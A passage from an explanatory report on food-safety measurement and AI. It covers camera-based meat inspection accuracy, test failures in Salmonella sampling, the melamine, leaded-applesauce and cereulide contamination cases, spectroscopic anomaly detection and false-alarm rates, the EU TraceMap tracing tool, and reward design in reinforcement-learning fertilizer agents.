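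where *Se* is sensitivity, *Sp* is specificity, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the camera and the inspectors. Similar formulas cover the carcasses that only one of them flags or that neither does. One day's results are not enough to solve for all the unknowns, but several days with different amounts of contamination can be.

*Automated Detection of Chronic Pleurisy in Pigs* (Olsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to 85,413 carcasses and treated each of 15 days as a separate population. That gives 45 independent proportions from which to estimate 19 unknowns. All three networks tested detected more pleurisy than the inspectors did, again with slightly more false alarms.

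The method assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from day to day. Its simplest form also assumes that the camera and the inspector make their errors independently. If both miss feces behind a flap of skin, the method will tend to overestimate how accurate they are.

Treating the inspectors as correct would be worse. *Cameras and AI to enhance the meat inspection process* (Lund, Dam and colleagues) shows how the results change in a similar set of 71,298 pigs.

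| What counts as the truth | Camera sensitivity | Camera specificity | Inspector sensitivity | Inspector specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class estimate | 31% | 97% | 20% | 99% |
| The inspectors' findings | 29% | 93% | – | – |
| The camera's findings | – | – | 30% | 97% |

In the second row, the camera's false alarms rise from 3% to 7% of clean carcasses, partly because detecting feces that the inspectors missed now counts as a mistake. Tuning the system to match inspectors as closely as possible would teach it to miss that contamination too.

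The institute also tried having an expert check carcasses right after the inspectors. The expert's presence measurably changed how much contamination the inspectors detected, which made a direct comparison difficult. The expert also missed some contamination.

Inspectors and the camera can also confuse feces with other marks. *Validation of Computer Vision Systems for Detecting Meat Inspection Findings* (Alban, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among carcasses inspectors had judged free of feces, the camera flagged 29.6% of those with oil on them but only 7.2% of the rest. The paper doesn't treat this as a major problem because staff have to remove both oil and feces. It would matter more if someone used the camera's counts to judge hygiene, since oil from a leaking machine could be mistaken for feces from careless gutting.

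The trial took place at one slaughterhouse, and its presenters include the developer and Denmark's agriculture and food industry body. *Vision til kødkontrol* adds that the data predate improvements made later in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, a 2026 review, argues that accuracy at a single plant is not enough, because lighting, camera position and line speed affect the results.

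### Why other studies report higher accuracy

The reported sensitivity and specificity of camera systems for meat inspection are generally above 80%, according to Duffy and colleagues. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks to Score Pneumonia in Slaughtered Pigs* reports figures close to 100% for telling healthy lungs from diseased ones. Lungs may be easier to judge than smears of feces, but the comparison was also easier, because the network was measured against veterinarians' annotations.

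*Opportunities for Regulatory Authorities to Assess Animal-Based Measures at the Slaughterhouse*, a review of such systems, notes that many studies compare the computer's scores with a person's scores of the same pictures. This tests whether the computer interprets a picture as a person would, but doesn't reveal what the picture failed to capture. In one small comparison, the scores for pig tails in photographs matched those given on the spot for 188 of 218 tails (86%).

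Veterinarians also disagree with each other. To develop VetInspector, a Danish system for chickens, veterinarians and supervised students graded pictures of about 3,000 carcasses, and veterinarians graded about 4,000 sets of organs. Duffy and colleagues report that the graders disagreed about how severe the lesions were and which birds to reject. VetInspector matched the grades they agreed on about 90% of the time, but that test may have left out the disputed birds, which are the hardest to grade.

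Healthy birds also far outnumber diseased ones, so accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for the FDA's antibiotics model. *VetInspector* (Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues, 2025) lists this imbalance and the lack of a definitive reference test among the difficulties of validating the system.

Somebody also has to decide how severe a lesion must be before a bird is unfit to eat. For VetInspector, Denmark's food authority made that decision. Alban and colleagues describe an attempt to set common thresholds across Europe by asking 155 official veterinarians when they would reject a carcass. The researchers set each threshold at the point where about two-thirds agreed, so many veterinarians would still judge some carcasses differently from a camera that applied the thresholds perfectly.

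The European Commission accepted the first two VetInspector stations in 2021 as a tool to support inspectors. EU rules also let authorities inspect only a sample of each flock if the slaughterhouse has a detection system that satisfies the official veterinarian. The Danish Teknologisk Institut's *Visionhjælpeværktøj til ind- og udvendig kontrol* (2018) similarly suggests that staff might need to check only the chickens the system flags, which would considerably reduce their workload if it flagged fewer than 10%. Checking only flagged chickens would also bring back selective labels, unless inspectors kept checking some of the unflagged ones.

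### Bacteria that leave no visible sign

Salmonella and Campylobacter are two of the most common bacterial causes of food poisoning, and both can live in the guts of animals that look healthy. Traditional meat inspection was a response to other diseases, such as tuberculosis and the parasitic worm Trichinella. Between 2011 and 2013, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that traditional inspection largely cannot detect the hazards that now matter most in meat. For poultry, the authority named Salmonella, Campylobacter and certain antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Duffy and colleagues, who summarize its opinions, add chemical contaminants such as dioxins.

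A camera could therefore agree with inspectors on every bird and detect neither Salmonella nor Campylobacter. The Danish statistics don't solve this problem, because the "true" state that the model estimates is whatever the camera and the inspectors are both meant to detect, which is visible feces. Bacteria that neither can see don't affect their agreement, so even if the camera's sensitivity were 100%, we wouldn't know how many carcasses with Salmonella had passed.

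Visible feces are a useful proxy for bacterial contamination, since gut bacteria reach the meat in feces. But not all feces contain Salmonella, and a carcass can pick up bacteria from a knife or another carcass without looking dirty. The Danish trial did not include laboratory tests for bacteria, so it is unknown how much safer the camera makes the meat. Swabbing a random sample of flagged and unflagged carcasses would show how closely the camera's flags match bacterial contamination.

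Cameras measure visible defects and miss bacteria, a weakness human inspectors share. It would become more dangerous if a slaughterhouse or regulator did less laboratory testing because of a good camera score.

### What cameras can contribute

Many visible defects matter for reasons other than food poisoning. A farmer can learn from a high rate of pleurisy that the herd has a breathing problem, and tail bites are a sign of poor welfare. Cameras can record these defects for every animal. Inspectors usually score 100 feet per chicken flock for footpad sores, while an automatic system made by Meyn can score about 99% of the flock's feet. An early study found poor agreement between that system and a human expert, but a later one found a strong correlation. Duffy and colleagues suggest that healthier herds should also carry fewer food safety risks.

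Visual-only inspection can also be safer, because inspectors who cut and handle carcasses may carry bacteria from one to the next. The European Food Safety Authority recommended it for low-risk animals for this reason. *Development and test of a visual-only meat inspection system for heavy pigs*, an Italian trial, found lesions in 52% of pigs with visual-only inspection, compared with 42% with the traditional method. Some of the gap is probably due to training, because the veterinarians using the traditional method had not been trained to classify lesions before the trial. But at 380 pigs an hour, they also had less than 10 seconds for each animal and spent some of that time cutting.

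Cameras could also free staff for work that does address bacteria, such as taking samples or checking how well a plant cleans its equipment. Several European countries are short of meat inspectors, so the benefit could be substantial, depending on how slaughterhouses and governments use the time saved. The first aim listed in *Vision til kødkontrol* is to make pig slaughterhouses more profitable, and Duffy and colleagues list faster lines among the main advantages of cameras. Neither goal conflicts with safety by itself, but a plant could achieve both without taking more samples.

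### Rare diseases, dirty lenses and lost skills

Participants in the FSA Science Council's 2025 workshop warned of missed rare diseases, drift and "automation creep", in which inspectors gradually leave too much to the machine and lose their own skills. Their warnings were expert opinion rather than measured results, and they recommended long trials and repeated validation.

Suppose a rare disease affects one pig in 100,000. On the Danish line, which runs at 428 carcasses an hour, a case would pass about once every 234 hours. Collecting 1,000 examples to train a network would take around 100 million pigs.

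There is already some evidence of drift. *Vision til kødkontrol* reports that the camera housings often get dirty or coated with limescale, and that the original lighting tended to change color with time and temperature. The institute replaced the lights and wrote software to detect dirty housings, but software can't correct a change in the labels. According to Olsen and colleagues, Danish official inspection stopped treating healed pleurisy as relevant in June 2025. If inspectors stop recording it, the pleurisy network will lose its source of new labels, much as Chicago's model did when the city changed its food code.

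Inspectors provide many of the labels and are supposed to catch the camera's errors, so if they lost skill, the labels would become less accurate and more errors would go unnoticed. The Danish trial measured inspectors who still did the whole job themselves. A study of whether their detection changes after a year of working with the camera would be more informative.

### When the Salmonella test missed Salmonella

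Laboratory tests can detect invisible hazards, but they can also fail. The clearest documented case did not involve AI. It comes from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat and poultry in the United States.

To test a chicken carcass for Salmonella, an FSIS inspector rinses it in buffered peptone water and sends the liquid to a laboratory. The plant has usually already treated the carcass with sanitizer to kill bacteria. If some sanitizer drips into the sample, it can keep killing bacteria on the way to the laboratory, and the test may come back negative even though live Salmonella remain on the chicken.

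Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture studied the problem at FSIS's request. In April 2016, FSIS invited suppliers to provide a new liquid based on their research, in a tender reposted by SAM Daily (2016). The liquid contains ingredients that neutralize sanitizer. FSIS began using it on July 1, according to Food Safety's *Poultry Carcass Treatment Can Cause False-Negatives in Salmonella Testing* (2016) and Food Safety News' *USDA introduces ‘fix’ in testing for Salmonella in poultry* (2016).

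The share of carcass samples positive for Salmonella then roughly tripled, from 1.9% to 5.8%. These figures come from FSIS's own analysis, *Comparison in the Recovery of Salmonella from Poultry Slaughter Establishments* (Williams and Hretz, 2018), which compared 9,447 samples from before the change with 9,108 from after it, at 210 plants. The abrupt increase remained clear after accounting for a gradual trend over time, and its size varied widely between companies.

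This comparison can't rule out that contamination rose at the same time, but a sudden threefold increase across the industry would be a remarkable coincidence. If the new solution explains the whole difference, the old test was missing about two of every three positive carcasses.

Errors of that size could easily change which plants passed. FSIS's performance standard allowed a plant at most five positives in 51 carcass samples. With a reliable test, a hypothetical plant with Salmonella on 15% of its carcasses would exceed that limit about 80% of the time. If sanitizer hid two-thirds of the positives, only 5% of the plant's samples would test positive, and it would exceed the limit about 4% of the time.

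Some of the industry's apparent progress under the old test may also have come from sanitizer in the samples. Before the change, the Consumer Federation of America (2016) argued that the research called into question the falling Salmonella rates FSIS had reported each year. Later figures support this. When FSIS gave larger plants more weight, the rate in the first year with the new solution was 4.74%, almost the same as the 4.58% it had used to set the carcass standard in 2011.

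There is no evidence that plants chose sanitizers to beat the test, but any plant that used a long-lasting one would have got better results anyway. A model trained on these results to predict which plants had Salmonella would have learned partly which plants used such sanitizers. Its training labels would have changed abruptly in July 2016 without any change in the chickens.

Fixing the Salmonella test then caused a problem with the Campylobacter test. FSIS's *Constituent Update Special Alert* (2018) reports that after the switch, laboratories found much less Campylobacter in chicken parts and on turkey carcasses. The agency compared its usual method with one that gives injured bacteria time to recover and grow. On chicken carcasses, the usual method found Campylobacter in 1% of samples and the new one in 18%. FSIS adopted the new method and stopped judging plants against its Campylobacter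 standards until it could write new ones. A later FSIS directive, *Salmonella and Campylobacter Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products*, says the agency still tests for Campylobacter but does not use the results to assess plants.

### Faster lines and a yes-or-no standard

The US Salmonella standard also counts positive samples without considering how many bacteria they contain or how dangerous the strain is. A carcass with a few cells of a mild strain counts the same as one covered in a strain that often puts people in hospital. In August 2024 FSIS proposed a rule that would have measured both and barred the sale of raw poultry with at least 10 Salmonella per gram and any detectable amount of the strains of greatest concern. The agency withdrew the proposal in April 2025, so the standard still rewards plants for having fewer positive samples, whatever the strain.

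The United States has also been moving toward faster slaughter lines. Plants under its newer chicken inspection system are usually limited to 140 birds a minute, but some have waivers to run at 175. In March 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced that it would extend those waivers and begin writing rules to make higher speeds permanent. An inspector has about 0.34 seconds for each bird at 175 birds a minute, compared with 0.43 seconds at 140. Inspectors would probably miss more at the higher speed, which would make their records worse labels for training a camera.

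Higher line speeds reduce the share of birds the laboratory test covers unless FSIS takes more samples, though they don't affect the test directly. The agency's analysis used 9,108 samples, about 43 per plant, which inspectors collected over more than a year. A line running at 140 birds a minute processes 43 birds in 18 seconds.

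## Milk, spices and infant formula: contaminants the routine test does not look for

FSIS's old Salmonella test gave wrong results because sanitizer got into the samples. A laboratory can also run a test correctly and still miss a hazard because the test measures something else. In China in 2008, a chemical used to make plastics passed dairy companies' quality checks as protein and made hundreds of thousands of children ill. AI played no part, but this was a specification failure, and its harm is well documented. Lead in American applesauce and a bacterial toxin in European infant formula later got past routine checks too. Machine learning could help catch such contaminants, but it works much better on known ones.

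### How melamine counted as protein

Before the scandal, China's major dairy companies bought most of their raw milk from small farms and households. *Quality control in food supply chain management* (Chen, Zhang and Delaurentis, 2013) reports that the companies graded this milk by its protein content. They paid less for milk below the standard, sometimes too little to cover the cost of producing it.

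The usual test estimates protein indirectly, by measuring nitrogen. Scientific American's *Protein Pretense* describes the method, which dates from the late 1800s. A strong acid breaks down the sample and releases its nitrogen, which the laboratory converts to ammonia and measures. The laboratory then multiplies the amount of nitrogen by a standard factor, 6.38 for milk. This works well for pure milk, because fat and carbohydrates contain no nitrogen.

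Melamine, a cheap chemical used in plastics and glues, is about two-thirds nitrogen by mass, as the National Academies note. One gram of it therefore reads as

0.666 × 6.38 ≈ 4.25 grams of protein

Suppose a dealer adds 100 grams of water to a kilogram of milk that contains 32 grams of protein. The mixture needs another 3.2 grams of protein, or three-quarters of a gram of melamine, to pass as undiluted milk.

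*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), an account by World Health Organization staff, reports that people added melamine to milk at collecting stations. It cites a study of 40 milk powders, collected at random from children's homes, that were made by Sanlu, the company at the center of the scandal. Of these, 93% contained melamine, at a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram. A kilogram of powder with that much melamine would test as having about 8 grams more protein than it contained.

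China's health ministry counted 294,000 cases and six deaths by December 1, 2008. IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010), a case study by a risk-policy institute, reports that 51,900 children went to hospital. Most had kidney stones or other urinary problems. At the median melamine level in the worst-affected brand, babies were taking in 40 to 120 times the amount that WHO's experts later judged tolerable. The official count is probably too low, because many children with stones had no symptoms. Doctors who screened 2,085 children found stones in 348, only a quarter of whom had symptoms.

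The pressure to show enough protein came partly from an earlier safety reform. In 2004, 13 Chinese babies died after drinking fake formula made of starch and sugar, and the government responded with strict nutrition requirements. A nitrogen test works well against that fraud, since starch and sugar contain no nitrogen. But real protein was expensive, so the requirements also created a market for anything that registered as protein on the test, an example of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

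Melamine in pet food had already killed at least 1,000 American cats and dogs in 2007, and IRGC describes its use in Chinese animal feed as something of an open secret. Parents began complaining to Sanlu in December 2007. Chinese authorities told WHO that the company found melamine in its products in June 2008 but did not tell the local government until August, and that the provincial government heard only on September 9. IRGC says Sanlu confirmed the contamination on August 2, and links the delay after that to orders to suppress bad news during the Beijing Olympics. The protein test explains how melamine got into the milk, but only part of why children went on drinking it for so long.

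Governments then set limits for melamine, most commonly 1 milligram per kilogram in infant food, and laboratories began testing for it. Those tests do not detect other nitrogen-rich powders. Infrared testing is a more general solution, because the bonds between amino acids in protein absorb infrared light in a recognizable way and melamine has no such bonds. Grain companies were already using this method to screen more than 90% of the world's wheat when Scientific American covered the pet-food deaths, but the wider food industry hesitated, partly because of the cost of setting it up for many different products. Even a perfect protein test would not show whether someone had added cheap protein from a source other than cows.

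### Lead in cinnamon applesauce

Between November 2022 and October 2023, nearly 3 million pouches of cinnamon applesauce from the Ecuadorian company Austrofood reached the market, mostly in the United States. Some were meant for babies as young as six months. The cinnamon contained lead chromate, a yellow pigment. The leading hypothesis in FDA's *Investigation of Elevated Lead & Chromium Levels* (2023) is that someone added it for profit. Lead chromate makes spices heavier and brighter, and a buyer can check both qualities by weighing and looking.

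FDA's *AUSTROFOOD S.A.S* (2024), a warning letter to the company, shows that Austrofood had considered lead in two versions of its hazard analysis, the first step in HACCP. In the November 2022 version, the company listed lead as a possible hazard in raw materials generally, but concluded that it needed no special control and cited an analysis of heavy metals. In the September 2023 version, it listed lead in cinnamon specifically, but dismissed the hazard because the supplier had no history of problems. The company relied on certificates from that supplier. Its own rules required a yearly visit to suppliers in Ecuador, but it had only reviewed this supplier's paperwork.

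A risk model that scores suppliers by their past violations would make the same mistake if hardly anyone had tested their cinnamon for lead.

One of the American importers, Purcell International, relied mainly on audits of Austrofood. According to FDA's *Purcell International* (2024), the audit records did not address how Austrofood controlled lead in the applesauce. The importer also had one laboratory test result, from June 2023, which showed less than 0.08 parts per million (ppm) of lead. Pennsylvania officials later found 1.44 ppm in applesauce from the recalled batches. The June result was not necessarily wrong, since the test may have covered a cleaner batch. But it offered little reassurance, because a pouch with seven times FDA's proposed limit of 0.01 ppm for such foods would have given the same result.

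Border checks were unlikely to catch the contamination. FDA's *Post-Incident Response Activities* reports that import sampling had stopped some leaded cinnamon before, but that such programs test only a small share of imports. This cinnamon also arrived already mixed into applesauce. FDA had little power over the firm that sold the cinnamon to Austrofood because that firm did not export to the United States.

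The best place to test for lead was the cinnamon. FDA found 5,110 ppm and 2,270 ppm of lead in two cinnamon samples, compared with 2.18 ppm in an applesauce pouch from a Dollar Tree store. If those samples are typical, cinnamon made up only 0.04% to 0.1% of the applesauce, and mixing diluted the lead at least 1,000-fold. A crude test of each cinnamon delivery would have found lead that a much more sensitive test of the finished product could miss.

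*Childhood Lead Exposure Linked to Apple Cinnamon Fruit Puree Pouches* (Napier, Huneycutt and colleagues, 2024) describes how routine blood tests led investigators to the lead in the pouches. In the summer of 2023, tests in North Carolina found raised lead levels in four children from three homes, none of whom had symptoms. In the first home, an investigator found no obvious source but noticed that levels were rising at the same time in two siblings, aged one and three. Children of those ages put different things in their mouths, so the investigator suspected a food they shared. The parents remembered giving them the pouches, and in September the state laboratory found 1.9 ppm of lead in one. Tests in the other two homes gave similar results, and the FDA warned the public on October 28.

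By April 2024, states had reported 566 cases of lead poisoning, nearly all in children under six. *Investigation of Lead and Chromium Exposure After Consumption of Contaminated Cinnamon-Containing Applesauce* (Troeschel, Buser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as almost certainly an undercount. None of the reports mentioned a hospital stay, but lead can do lasting harm to a child's brain without obvious symptoms.

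North Carolina's broad testing seems to have helped find cases. The state requires blood tests for children on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and encourages them for everyone else at ages one and two. National guidance suggests testing mainly children with known risk factors, such as poverty or an old house. That should find more lead per test, for the same reason targeted inspections have a higher hit rate. But only 10 of the state's 22 cases were in children on Medicaid, and Napier and colleagues suggest that testing children more widely may have uncovered cases that would otherwise have been missed.

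The discovery also changed what officials looked for. The FDA tested ground cinnamon from discount stores, states sent in more results, and the agency issued a series of warnings about other brands in 2024.

### A toxin in infant formula

Cereulide is a toxin that the bacterium *Bacillus cereus* produces in food. It causes vomiting within hours, and young babies can become dangerously dehydrated. In late November 2025, a Swiss company found cereulide in formula at its factory in the Netherlands. ECDC and EFSA's *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026), an assessment by the EU's disease-control and food-safety agencies, traces the toxin to an oil rich in arachidonic acid, a fatty acid that manufacturers add to formula. The oil came from a producer in China.

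A second Swiss company had been blending this oil into mixes for formula factories. When it went back and tested its deliveries from April 2023 onward, it found that the contamination had begun in October 2024 and peaked in July 2025. It is unclear which companies, if any, tested the oil for cereulide before the discovery. Any such testing did not prevent the oil from reaching eight companies, which had to recall products.

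A product can test negative for the bacterium and still contain cereulide, because the toxin withstands heat that kills the bacteria that made it. A laboratory that found traces of cereulide in 2025 would also have had no agreed European level at which to act. EFSA published its safety threshold for infants on February 2, 2026, a week after France had adopted the same figure (Harvey, 2026, *EU food-safety body sets ceiling for cereulide in infant formula*).

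In the formula case, unlike the applesauce case, a company found the hazard before public health agencies did. Denmark was the first country to report sick babies, on December 19, nine days after the recall began. Doctors would have struggled to discover the hazard themselves because cereulide poisoning looks like a winter stomach virus, hospital laboratories can't routinely test for the toxin, and most European countries don't require doctors to report this kind of food poisoning.

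For the same reasons, nobody knows how many babies fell ill. By mid-February, six EU countries and Britain had described about 140 infants with symptoms, but they used different criteria, and Denmark's 32 cases came from parents' reports. Belgium had the firmest evidence, because samples from eight babies there tested positive. Most cases were mild. France was investigating the deaths of two babies who had drunk recalled formula, but had found no link to the formula.

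### Known adulterants and unusual samples

In theory, a machine could check every delivery of milk or oil for anything strange. Infrared spectroscopy is the usual candidate because it is fast and leaves the sample intact. The instrument shines infrared light on the sample and records how much it absorbs at each of several hundred wavelengths. Fat, protein, sugar and water each absorb in their own pattern, and the curve, called a spectrum, is the sum of these patterns.

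The simplest way to use machine learning here is to train a model on known adulterants, substances that people add to food to cheat. Researchers prepare samples with and without melamine, record their spectra, and train the model to identify the wavelengths that best separate the two groups or predict the amount of melamine. The review *Mid-Infrared Spectroscopy as a Valuable Tool to Tackle Food Analysis* describes a model of this type for infant formula. García-Miguel and colleagues prepared 40 samples containing melamine or cyanuric acid, a related chemical that makes melamine more harmful to the kidneys. They used partial least squares, which condenses the spectrum into a few combinations of wavelengths that track the concentration.

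The model was validated on only five of the samples. If a detector gets five out of five right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 45%. A larger test of the same design would only show how well the model measures melamine and cyanuric acid. A model trained to sort milk into "clean", "melamine" and "urea" has to put milk containing a new chemical into one of those groups, and "clean" may well be the closest. The usual test on held-back samples won't reveal this, so researchers would have to leave one adulterant out of the training data and test the model on it.

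The alternative is to model the normal product and flag anything that doesn't fit. Developers collect spectra from many ordinary samples and find the few patterns that explain most of the differences among them, such as more fat or less water. For each new sample, the software finds the combination of these patterns that comes closest to its spectrum. It then adds up the squared gaps that remain:

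*Q* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

Here *xᵢ* is the sample's absorption at wavelength *i*, and *x̂ᵢ* is the closest value that the normal patterns can produce. The software flags the sample if *Q* is above a cutoff, which developers might set so that it flags 1% of ordinary samples.

Suppose ordinary milk always absorbs about twice as much light at one wavelength as at another. Readings of 1.2 and 0.6 are normal, and so are 0.8 and 0.4. A sample with readings of 1.2 and 0.4 is suspicious, although each number is ordinary on its own. The software can flag it even if its training data did not include the chemical responsible.

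This method could in principle detect a new adulterant like melamine, but it has to be trained on clean samples. If someone had trained such a model in 2008 on Sanlu's own powder, 93% of the samples might have contained melamine. The model would then have classified melamine as part of normal milk, and it might even have flagged pure milk as abnormal.

The contaminant must also change the spectrum enough to be detected. Melamine made up about one part in 500 of the typical Sanlu powder. EFSA's threshold for cereulide is 0.014 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, so a 5-kilogram baby who drinks 800 milliliters of formula in a day would reach it at about 0.09 micrograms per liter. That is less than one part in ten billion, and the fat, protein and sugar in the formula would hide its signal. Lead in the applesauce, at about two parts per million, would be similarly hard to detect. The contamination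 may be easier to detect in the cinnamon, where the lead content of the worst sample implies that it was about 0.8% lead chromate. A scan of the spice might have flagged that, but nobody tried it.

According to Scientific American, laboratories have to calibrate an infrared instrument for each chemical they want to measure, and won't find those they aren't looking for. But an unexplained spike in the spectrum can still show that something is there, and other tests can then identify it.

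### A hundred false alarms for each bad lot

Serious contamination is rare, so most of the food that even a very accurate detector flags will be good. Suppose one lot in 10,000 is bad and a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of a million lots, 100 are bad and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good lots, or 9,999. That is 101 false alarms for each bad lot it catches.

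In general, if *p* is the share of lots that are bad, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the number of false alarms for each true alarm is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*) / (*p* × *Se*)

The table gives this figure for other cases, keeping sensitivity at 99%.

| Bad lots | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity | 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
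| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 10 | 1 |

A specificity of 99.99% would solve most of the problem, but it is hard to prove. Developers would have to run a detector on about 30,000 clean lots without a single false alarm to be reasonably sure that its specificity was that high.

A hundred false alarms may be acceptable if checking them is cheap. For melamine, a laboratory can run a specific test on each lot the detector flags. It would test about 101 lots out of 10,000 and still find the bad one 99% of the time.

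Checking is much harder when the software reports only that a sample is unusual. The laboratory doesn't know which chemical to test for, and a flagged lot that passes ten specific tests might fail an eleventh. A change of season, breed or feed can also make good milk look unusual. If the errors were random, scanning a second sample from each flagged lot would cut false alarms from 101 to about one for each true alarm. But milk that looks unusual because the cows changed feed will look unusual again in the second sample.

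A factory is then tempted to raise the cutoff until the number of alarms is manageable. This increases the share of alarms that turn out to be real, but the detector also misses more of the subtle contamination it was supposed to find. A factory that judges the detector only by that share will see an improvement.

Gossner and colleagues report that 22 manufacturers were selling contaminated formula in 2008. With contamination that common, finding enough clean milk to define "normal" would have been a much bigger problem than false alarms.

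### TraceMap and the search for affected products

Once someone identifies a hazard, investigators have to find out where it went. In March 2026 the European Commission launched TraceMap, an AI platform for this work, and opened it to food authorities in every EU country. According to Food Industry Network's *European Commission launches AI TraceMap tool to combat food fraud and outbreaks*, TraceMap combines records from several EU systems, including the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF), through which countries warn each other about unsafe products, and TRACES, which handles trade documents.

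Investigators trace contamination by following deliveries from company to company. They can start with a contaminated oil and work forward to the blenders that bought it, the factories those blenders supplied, and the products on sale, or start with a sick baby's formula and work backward to its ingredients. Software that links the records can do this much faster than officials who phone each company in turn.

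The formula recall suited such a tool because most of the eight companies had received the oil through different suppliers, so a factory might not have known that it shared a source with a competitor. The Commission told Food Safety Magazine that a pilot version of TraceMap helped to identify affected products and inform the recall. That is plausible, but it does not establish how much faster the recall went or how many products investigators would have missed without the tool.

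The Swiss company, not TraceMap, first found the cereulide in its factory, and the blender's laboratory tests showed when the contamination began. TraceMap's data could hardly have revealed the contamination, because a delivery of contaminated oil has the same paperwork as a clean one.

The Commission also wants TraceMap to detect fraud, and trade records could help with some kinds. If a collecting station sells more milk than its suppliers' cows can produce, someone may be adding water. That check might have caught the Chinese milk dealers, if small farms and collecting stations kept honest records. It would not have caught the cinnamon fraud, because the pigment added less than 1% to the weight.

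Past alerts are also a limited guide to new hazards. Euronews (2026) reports that RASFF received 5,250 notifications in 2024, about a third of them border rejections, mainly over pesticide residues in fruit and vegetables from Türkiye, Egypt and India. A model trained on such alerts would learn very little about toxins in an oil for baby formula. According to the European Commission, the EU has since adopted a test protocol for cereulide and amended its import rules. But these measures, like the American checks on Indonesian shrimp, address a known hazard.

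Even a known hazard can be traced only as far as the records go. In January 2026 the Commission asked, through an international network of food authorities, which batches of the Chinese oil were contaminated, where they had gone and what had caused the problem. By February 13, China had not provided the information.

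## Farms: maximizing yield

Some contaminants enter food or water long before there is a shipment to test. For example, the amount of fertilizer a farmer spreads affects how much nitrate washes into groundwater that people nearby may drink. Researchers are building software that makes daily decisions about fertilizer, irrigation and greenhouse climate. The software learns to maximize a score that is usually close to yield or profit. Nearly all of this work takes place in simulators, so it can reveal weaknesses in the software but can't show harm on real farms.

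### Learning from simulated seasons

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to favor the actions that bring higher rewards. In a simulated maize field, the agent receives data such as the growth stage and the day's rainfall, and chooses how much nitrogen to apply. The simulator then calculates the next day's conditions. After many simulated seasons, the agent has a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation.

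Training a learning agent takes far more seasons than any farmer will see. In *gym-DSSAT*, Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022) connected an agent to DSSAT, a crop model that agronomists have developed over 30 years. The agent trained on a million simulated seasons, which took about an hour and a half on a laptop.

A simple reward for one season is

*R* = *pY* − *cN* − *wL*

where *Y* is the yield, *p* the crop price, *N* the fertilizer applied and *c* its cost. *L* is the nitrogen leached, meaning washed below the roots by rain, and the weight *w* is the profit the owner would give up to prevent one kilogram of leaching.

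The table shows a hypothetical hectare where maize sells for $0.16 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $0.80. The best reward in each column is in bold.

| Nitrogen applied (kg) | Yield (kg) | Leached (kg) | Reward, *w* = 0 | Reward, *w* = 2 | Reward, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7,500 | 12 | 1,160 | 1,136 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 9,000 | 18 | 1,360 | 1,324 | **1,180** |
| 150 | 9,800 | 30 | 1,448 | **1,388** | 1,148 |
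| 200 | 10,100 | 50 | **1,456** | 1,356 | 956 |
| 250 | 10,150 | 80 | 1,424 | 1,264 | 624 |

With a weight of zero on leaching, the agent applies 200 kilograms. The last 50 kilograms earn only $8 and cause 20 kilograms of leaching, so the agent stops applying them at any weight above $0.40 per kilogram of leaching. Cutting the dose again, from 150 to 100 kilograms, costs $88 and prevents only 12 kilograms of leaching, so the agent does it only if the weight is above $7.33. The simulator can't determine the right weight, because that depends on who drinks the water and how much whoever sets the reward values their health.

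### Less fertilizer, but not always less leaching

Many experiments leave out *L* and rely on the fertilizer term to limit pollution. In gym-DSSAT's standard fertilizer task, the reward is the nitrogen the plants take up minus half the nitrogen applied. Gautron and colleagues tested the learned policy and the fertilizer schedule from a 1982 field experiment over 1,000 new seasons of simulated Florida weather. The policy used 28% less fertilizer than the schedule and produced 6% less grain.

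Nitrogen leaching did not fall under the learned policy. It averaged 18.3 kilograms per hectare, compared with 18.0 under the 1982 schedule, a difference small enough to be due to chance. (The learned policy's leaching is slightly lower according to the paper's text but slightly higher in its table.) A field with no fertilizer at all leached 15.9 kilograms, so most of the leached nitrogen came from the soil, and applying less fertilizer could not have reduced leaching much.

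In *CropGym*, Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis (2021) used a similar reward for Dutch winter wheat, equal to the extra grain that fertilizer produced minus the amount of fertilizer multiplied by a weight of 10. A kilogram of fertilizer was therefore worth applying only if it added more than 10 kilograms of grain. A weight of about 1 would have matched the farmer's costs. The agent earned more reward than standard practice in three of four test years, and Overweg and colleagues concluded that such agents can find policies with less environmental impact. They did not report leaching, so their evidence for this is reduced fertilizer use, which was a poor guide in gym-DSSAT.

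The timing of nitrogen applications can matter as much as the dose. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) included leaching in the agent's reward. In a simulated Florida field without irrigation, the agent and a standard schedule both applied 80 kilograms of nitrogen, but 33 kilograms leached with the agent and 65 with the schedule. The agent made no real difference in Iowa, where almost nothing leached under either.

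The leaching penalty probably contributed little to the Florida result. Its weight was so small that the 32 kilograms saved added only 3.2 points to the reward, out of a total gain of 167. Almost all the rest came from heavier plants. The agent's crop took up 105 kilograms of nitrogen compared with 66, which left less in the soil for rain to wash away. Here the agent could reduce pollution by growing a better crop, but a designer can't assume that better crops will always mean less pollution.

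### Twenty tonnes of free nitrogen

The clearest specification failure in this research comes from Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. They trained five policies to manage fertilizer and irrigation for simulated Florida maize, each with a different reward. The table shows four of these policies and a schedule based on a local growers' guide, with all figures in kilograms per hectare.

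| Policy | Nitrogen applied | Nitrogen leached | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growers' guide | 360 | 213 | 10,772 |
| Profit | 200 | 36 | 10,852 |
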